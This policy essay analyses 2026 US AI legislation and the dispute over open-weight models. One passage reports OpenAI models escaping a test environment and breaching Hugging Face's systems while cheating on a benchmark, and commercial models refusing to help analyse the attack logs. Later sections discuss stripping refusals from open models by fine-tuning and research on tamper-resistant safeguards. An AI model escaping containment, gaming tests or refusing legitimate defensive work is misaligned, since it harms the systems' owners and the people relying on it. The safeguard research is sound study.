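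The bill's strongest power, which applies to every tier, lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines such a risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, while a final order lasts 90 days and the Secretary can renew it on a new finding. A developer can ask for a hearing within the department, but except for constitutional claims, it cannot go to court until the order is final. The government can therefore stop a model without requiring all developers to get permission in advance.

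Open-weight developers could meet most of these duties. The framework must cover the security of "nonpublic" weights, a word that allows for public ones. The bill does not forbid releasing weights, but lists it as an example of a change that can require a new report. The risk to open release is in the top tier, where an IVO could judge that publishing a particular model's weights is not safe enough, and later regulations could make some of the IVO's recommendations compulsory. Only companies with billions in revenue would face this risk, but it would also affect everyone who builds on their weights.

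In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, cosponsor Scott Franklin said the bill covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. That is true of the top tier, but the bottom tier has no revenue or spending test, so small developers are protected only by the cost of performing 10^26 operations.

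King supports the bill but finds two gaps. A company could spend well over $10 billion and stay out of the top tier because it has not yet earned $5 billion, so King would put a company in that tier if it met either test. Commerce may also raise the compute threshold but never lower it, even if better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute. Both gaps favour newcomers. King's changes would make the bill safer but a little harder on well-funded challengers, about as direct a trade-off between safety and competition as either bill contains.

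The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September, and the bill was still before Congress in October.

### A startup that fine-tunes an open model

Suppose a startup takes an open-weight model that someone else trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^22. The fine-tuning costs about $14,000 at the prices used above and accounts for about 0.003% of the model's total compute.

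Under SB 1047, the startup would have had none of a developer's duties, because it used one three-thousandth of the compute that would have made it the developer of a new model. The original developer would have stayed responsible for its own model, but probably not for everything the startup did to it. Read literally, the final text makes the original developer responsible for a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. That looks like a drafting error, since it excludes nearly every fine-tuned copy anyone would make, and a court would have had to decide how to read it.

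The FRONTIER Act does not make clear whether a developer must count compute that another company used to train the original model. It counts the compute from "the original training run" and from any later fine-tuning or "other substantial modification the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If the original run counts even when another company did it, the startup's model stands at 3.0001 × 10^26 operations and the startup is a frontier developer. If each developer counts only its own compute, the startup's total is one ten-thousandth of the threshold and it has no duties under the Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office repeats "the original training run" without specifying whose run it means.

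On the stricter reading, the startup would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It would also have to publish a report on its model, but only if the model was new or included a "substantial modification". The bill defines that as a significant change in how a model is deployed that requires a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk, and gives Commerce 180 days after enactment to write the criteria. Commerce could reasonably exempt a startup that taught the model to write insurance letters and require a report from one that stripped out its safety training. The criteria might also settle whether minor fine-tuning makes someone a frontier developer, but the bill doesn't require them to.

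The startup would owe none of the higher tiers' duties on either reading. The report would be short, with a contact address, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It would have to include risk assessments done under the developer's safety framework, but only large developers need a framework. Uncertainty about whether the startup is covered would be a more serious burden than the report. The penalty is up to $1 million for each day of a violation, and a company that spent $14,000 on computing could easily spend more than that on legal advice about whether it is covered. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence saying that developers count only their own compute.

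An emergency order would affect the startup's product more directly. Unless it says otherwise, the order covers fine-tuned copies of the suspended model and later models trained substantially on that model's outputs. It binds the original developer and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with the developer. It is unclear whether that includes a stranger who downloaded the weights months earlier.

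### Compliance costs and concentration

The best-known evidence that regulation can concentrate a technology market comes from Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg compared the outside vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement before and after enforcement began in May 2018.

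A week after enforcement began, the websites' use of vendors for visitors in the EU had fallen by 15%. Sites were more likely to drop small vendors than big ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Most of the increase came from vendors that handle personal data, and Google and Facebook gained relative share. By the end of 2018 the overall changes had faded, but the effect persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

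This supports the general claim that a rule can help incumbents even when nobody designed it to, but it applies poorly to SB 1047 or the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers. The GDPR applies to companies of almost any size, whereas these bills exempt small firms from most or all of their duties. The study also measured which vendors websites used, not who can afford to train a frontier model.

Part of it may still apply. The websites caused the concentration, because they were responsible for what their vendors did with visitors' data and dropped the vendors they were less sure of. A hospital or bank choosing an AI supplier might likewise prefer one with an outside audit, and a legal exemption would not help a small developer that had no audit to show. This is a guess about how customers would behave, but no threshold in either bill would prevent it.

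In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a company starting from nothing would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up the quality management system that the draft EU AI Act required for high-risk uses, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. For a company with €10 million in annual revenue, the top of the setup range is 3.3% of a year's revenue. But those rules cover uses such as hiring and medical devices, so they can easily apply to a small company.

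The FRONTIER Act's large tier starts at a very different scale, an average of $333 million a year in AI spending. If compliance cost $5 million a year, the hypothetical figure used earlier for licensing, a company at the bottom of that tier would pay 1.5% of its AI spending. A company at the bottom of the very large tier would pay 0.15%, before the cost of its IVO. The burden is regressive, but small compared with the cost of competing. It is much larger relative to revenue, since the first company may earn only $17 million a year and $5 million is 30% of that. But investors already covering losses of hundreds of millions would probably not give up over another $5 million.

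### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in ways that alarmed safety advocates. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that outside evaluators would register with Commerce but would not need a licence, and that developers could pay them. To block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk. The amount of harm required is much the same as in the FRONTIER Act, so the bills differ mainly in who decides whether to block a model and how fast they can do it.

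Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that Anthropic's draft would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators and would override state laws such as SB 53. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models escaping containment, but sees it overall as putting business interests ahead of safety.

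Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted and that its harm thresholds came from California law. He defended a meaningful role for the courts because the power to halt a model could be abused, and promised to rewrite the language on state laws. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the government might abuse such a power but thinks it has to act first and argue in court later. Sunil (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* that the company had told Congress in June not to override state laws without a "rigorous" federal one. Critics complain largely that the draft did not meet that standard.

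The draft fits badly with the capture that open-source advocates described in 2023. They expected incumbents to ask for demanding rules that smaller rivals could not afford. Anthropic asked for changes that would make audits cheaper and government intervention harder, which would help a challenger as much as a leader. The draft fits better with the older and more ordinary kind of capture, in which an industry weakens its own rules, and this time the accusation came from safety advocates.

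One company's draft does not prove what the others wanted in 2023, and Anthropic had its own reasons to fear officials with broad powers because it had clashed with the Trump administration. The draft may also change. Cimino wants the rewritten version to make clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators, which would address some of the safety advocates' criticism. But it could also leave developers with several sets of audit rules to follow, which Anthropic could afford more easily than a smaller rival.

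## The 2026 dispute over limits on open-weight models

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones. Axios reported on July 20, in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), that the release had revived efforts inside the administration to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. While the rules in the earlier cases put duties on developers, a ban of this kind would take away models that American companies were already using and that competed with those of American developers.

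Officials had considered several restrictions in 2025. One was to put Chinese AI labs on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would effectively stop Americans from accessing their models without a licence. Another was an executive order letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation blocked these plans, but some of them had since left.

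### What the government has decided since

Within days the administration signaled that it supported open weights but opposed copying. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model but also called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies that engaged in theft.

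In August the White House showed companies the voluntary testing framework that Trump's June order had called for. It covers only closed models, which the government would review for 30 days before release, and it disclaims any restriction on open models after release (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Officials told companies they were considering extending it to open models (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). They do not plan to publish the framework or its thresholds, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). This gives the companies at the meeting, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, an advantage over smaller developers who don't know the thresholds, although only closed models would face review. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), thought the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI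 oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation" (Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026)). By November 20 the administration was considering making US companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but had not restricted the models or punished their developers, according to a Reuters story on AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

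The government has gone further with its own purchases. The Pentagon already needs a waiver to use AI from DeepSeek or other Chinese developers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two bills that were still pending in October. One would extend the Pentagon's restriction to models derived from Chinese ones, and the other would bar federal agencies from buying software built on them. A startup that had fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen would have to rebuild its product or give up federal customers, while a company with its own frontier model would not face that choice.

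The harshest restriction of 2026 fell on an incumbent, Anthropic. On June 12 the Commerce Department required it to get a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality. They stayed off for nearly three weeks. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese developer Zhipu released a competing open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and promoted it by citing the ban as evidence that customers could not rely on American models, according to The Next Web.

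### The open letter

On July 24, twenty-five companies and organisations published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Mozilla, Meta, IBM, Microsoft, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz were among the first to sign. Like Mozilla's 2023 joint statement, the letter argues that openness makes AI safer, but it gives much more space to competition.

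They argue that open weights increase competition by letting organisations build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. In their view, the resulting rivalry among model developers, cloud providers, chipmakers and application companies lowers prices. They also argue that open weights protect customers from lock-in, because a company that holds the weights can adapt the model to its own data and run it wherever it likes. Anthropic's customers had just experienced the risk of such dependence in June, when they abruptly lost access to a model.

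The signatories also argue that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", since a breach or hidden fault in one would affect everyone who depends on it. This is a good argument for using many different models, but open weights do not guarantee that variety. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reported that developers had published more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face by March 2026. A flaw in the original could spread to many of them.

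The signatories want lawmakers to leave distillation alone and deal with unlawful extraction through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". They concede that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They oppose "premature restrictions" but don't specify what evidence would make a restriction timely.

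An incident that month gave some support to the point about defenders. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so it used open models it could run itself (Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*). One of them, GLM-5.2, reviewed more than 17,000 actions. Developers of closed models could fix this problem by giving vetted defenders fuller access, but no such arrangement was in place when Hugging Face needed help.

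### Who gains from open weights

Google and OpenAI signed the letter within days, and Willison counted 235 signatories by August 2 (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Anthropic was not among them. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI's signature is weak evidence that it changed its position, because the letter does not commit anyone to release weights.

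The other signatories had plenty to gain. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) points out that Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia. Replit builds products on other companies' models, and its president, Michele Catasta, welcomed the "price pressure" from China.

Anthropic sells closed models, and cheaper substitutes threaten that business. The company was preparing to list its shares after reaching a valuation of $965 billion in May, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, claimed that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". An anonymous source told Axios that leading labs or their allies had approached the administration every three to five months with an idea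 for banning open-source models. Anthropic denies ever advocating a ban. The source did not name Anthropic, and "allies" could mean almost anyone, so both accounts could be true.

### How much competition open models provide

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, and American companies use them. In October the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese, AsiaOne reported, though people who use a marketplace are probably unusually willing to switch models. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. Airbnb runs a customer service agent on Qwen, but said its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said one in four of all tokens comes from open models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026).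 Huang has an interest in the figure being high.

Luong found that Chinese labs charge far less for their top products than competitors elsewhere. Some of this price advantage may not last. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a November report with the House's China committee, described leading Chinese developers as running heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing. New licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing was weighing export limits on open-weight models (Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). A company can keep running a model it has downloaded whatever happens to later releases, though that model will gradually fall behind newer ones. There is less evidence that open models have forced the market leaders to cut prices. In late July Axios reported that businesses were still paying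 premium prices for Anthropic's models.

Most of the best Chinese models are open. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in congressional testimony by Mahmood (2026). The gap varies by skill and is changing fast. In July, British and American government evaluators found that Kimi K3 performed significantly worse than other frontier models on cyber tasks. In September, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, a model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee did not name the developer, but any American frontier developer competes with Zhipu.

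American open models have been weaker than Chinese ones. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June, scored 47.7 on an index of general ability, against 53.9 for Kimi K2.6, a predecessor of K3. A ban on Chinese models would therefore have left American companies with worse free alternatives and the closed developers with less competition. But open models are useful competitors because they lag closed models by only a short time, which also means that anyone can get dangerous capabilities within months.

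### Amodei's reply

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the letter on July 27 in a post on the company's website. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese ones. Such a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition", he wrote, but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. This is convincing about attackers, but some supporters of restrictions are worried about risks that do fall on legitimate businesses. The House committees fear that American companies will become dependent on Chinese suppliers, and that the models may behave in ways ordinary evaluations miss.

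Amodei most fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. That danger would exist whether or not the model was open. To prevent it, he wants tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", which lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.

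Openness matters more to Amodei's other fear, that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Like the supporters of licensing in 2023, he stresses that once a model's weights are public, its developer has little control over it and cannot recall it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, had made the same argument. Amodei therefore wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

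Amodei disputes the signatories' claim that broad access favours defenders, mainly using the example of biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Software defenders who find a flaw can often fix it and distribute the fix quickly, so the comparison with open-source software works better for cyberattacks than for biological attacks. Amodei thinks rigorous testing should settle such questions. Testing can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but not how fast a country could make and distribute a vaccine.

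### Masnick's rejoinder

Mike Masnick (2026) replied in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, on the technology blog Techdirt, that the company wanted to ban "everything that makes them good". He argued that if tests catch dangerous capabilities however a model acquired them, a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only hinders cheaper competitors. He also warned that mandatory testing could become a box-checking exercise that only the largest companies can afford.

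Masnick's argument about distillation addresses only one of Amodei's two fears. Safety tests would do nothing about a model trained in secret for the Chinese military, whereas less distillation might make that model weaker. But Masnick is right that Anthropic would be one of the main commercial beneficiaries of a crackdown on distillation, because open models would find it harder to catch up with Claude.

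A crackdown could also catch legitimate users. Chan told PBS that separating unauthorised distillation from ordinary requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". Anthropic can also do a good deal to protect its models without the government. According to Zhou, the company said in October that new technical defences had cut by 90 to 99% the amount of its models' reasoning that outsiders could extract. If so, the case for sanctions is weaker than it was in July.

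### Whether open and closed models could pass the same test

Amodei's testing rule would apply equally to open and closed models, but they might not have an equal chance of passing. Suppose an open model and a closed model could each give a novice working instructions for making a dangerous virus, but their developers have trained them to refuse. If testers examine the models as released, both pass, even though anyone can download the open one and train the refusals away. The House Homeland Security Committee put the cost of removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model at a few thousand dollars in computing.

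If testers remove the refusals before testing, both models fail. The closed developer could fairly object that its customers cannot do this, since it keeps the weights, screens requests and can close accounts. If testers instead test each model with the protections it will have in use, the closed model could pass, while the open one would fail.

Judging models with their protections in place would measure the danger best, but it would also help closed developers most. They would still have to deal with users who find ways around their safeguards and thieves who might steal the weights, but they can repair a safeguard that fails after release. The outside assessors in the FRONTIER Act would face the same problem if they had to judge an open release.

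Models that lack dangerous abilities could pass whether they were open or closed. If a model has such an ability, a closed developer needs to show that it can guard that ability, but an open developer needs to remove it so thoroughly that users cannot easily restore it.

### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested one way to do this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed text about dangerous biology from the training data, then tried to teach the finished models what they had missed. The 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. This was more than ten times better than existing safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

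That attack took about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, estimated in the same way as Llama 2's training, and would cost less than $20 at the prices assumed for the executive order. The experiment therefore does not show what an attacker with a few thousand dollars could do, though such an attacker might run out of suitable text before running out of money. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool.

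Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that small changes to an attack could defeat other safeguards that had held up in earlier tests. A developer who wanted to pass a mandatory test would need safeguards that withstand many kinds of attack, including some that nobody had invented at the time of the test.

Amodei pointed to research by AE Studio and Anthropic on "modular training strategies" as a possible way to make open models safer. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Igor Shilov, Alex Cloud and colleagues tried a related idea. They trained small models to store knowledge of a chosen subject in a dedicated set of parameters, then deleted those parameters. An attacker needed seven times as many fine-tuning steps to restore the knowledge as when a common method had removed it after training. A developer could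 in principle keep the full model on its own servers and publish a version without the dangerous knowledge.

These methods suit biology better than cybersecurity. Few customers would miss knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous, but finding and exploiting flaws in software draws on the same skills as writing it. An open developer that removed those skills might end up with a poor coding model. If so, a strict cyber test would hurt open models in coding, one of the most valuable parts of the market, even if developers solved the problem in biology.

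Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and he thinks China might cooperate, at least on biological weapons. Until it did, an American law would bind Nvidia, Meta and Reflection AI, a startup that released its first open-weight model in October, but Moonshot could keep publishing weights from Beijing. If American companies could still use untested Chinese models, the law would put American open-weight developers at a disadvantage. Barring companies from using those models would amount to the kind of ban that Amodei opposes.
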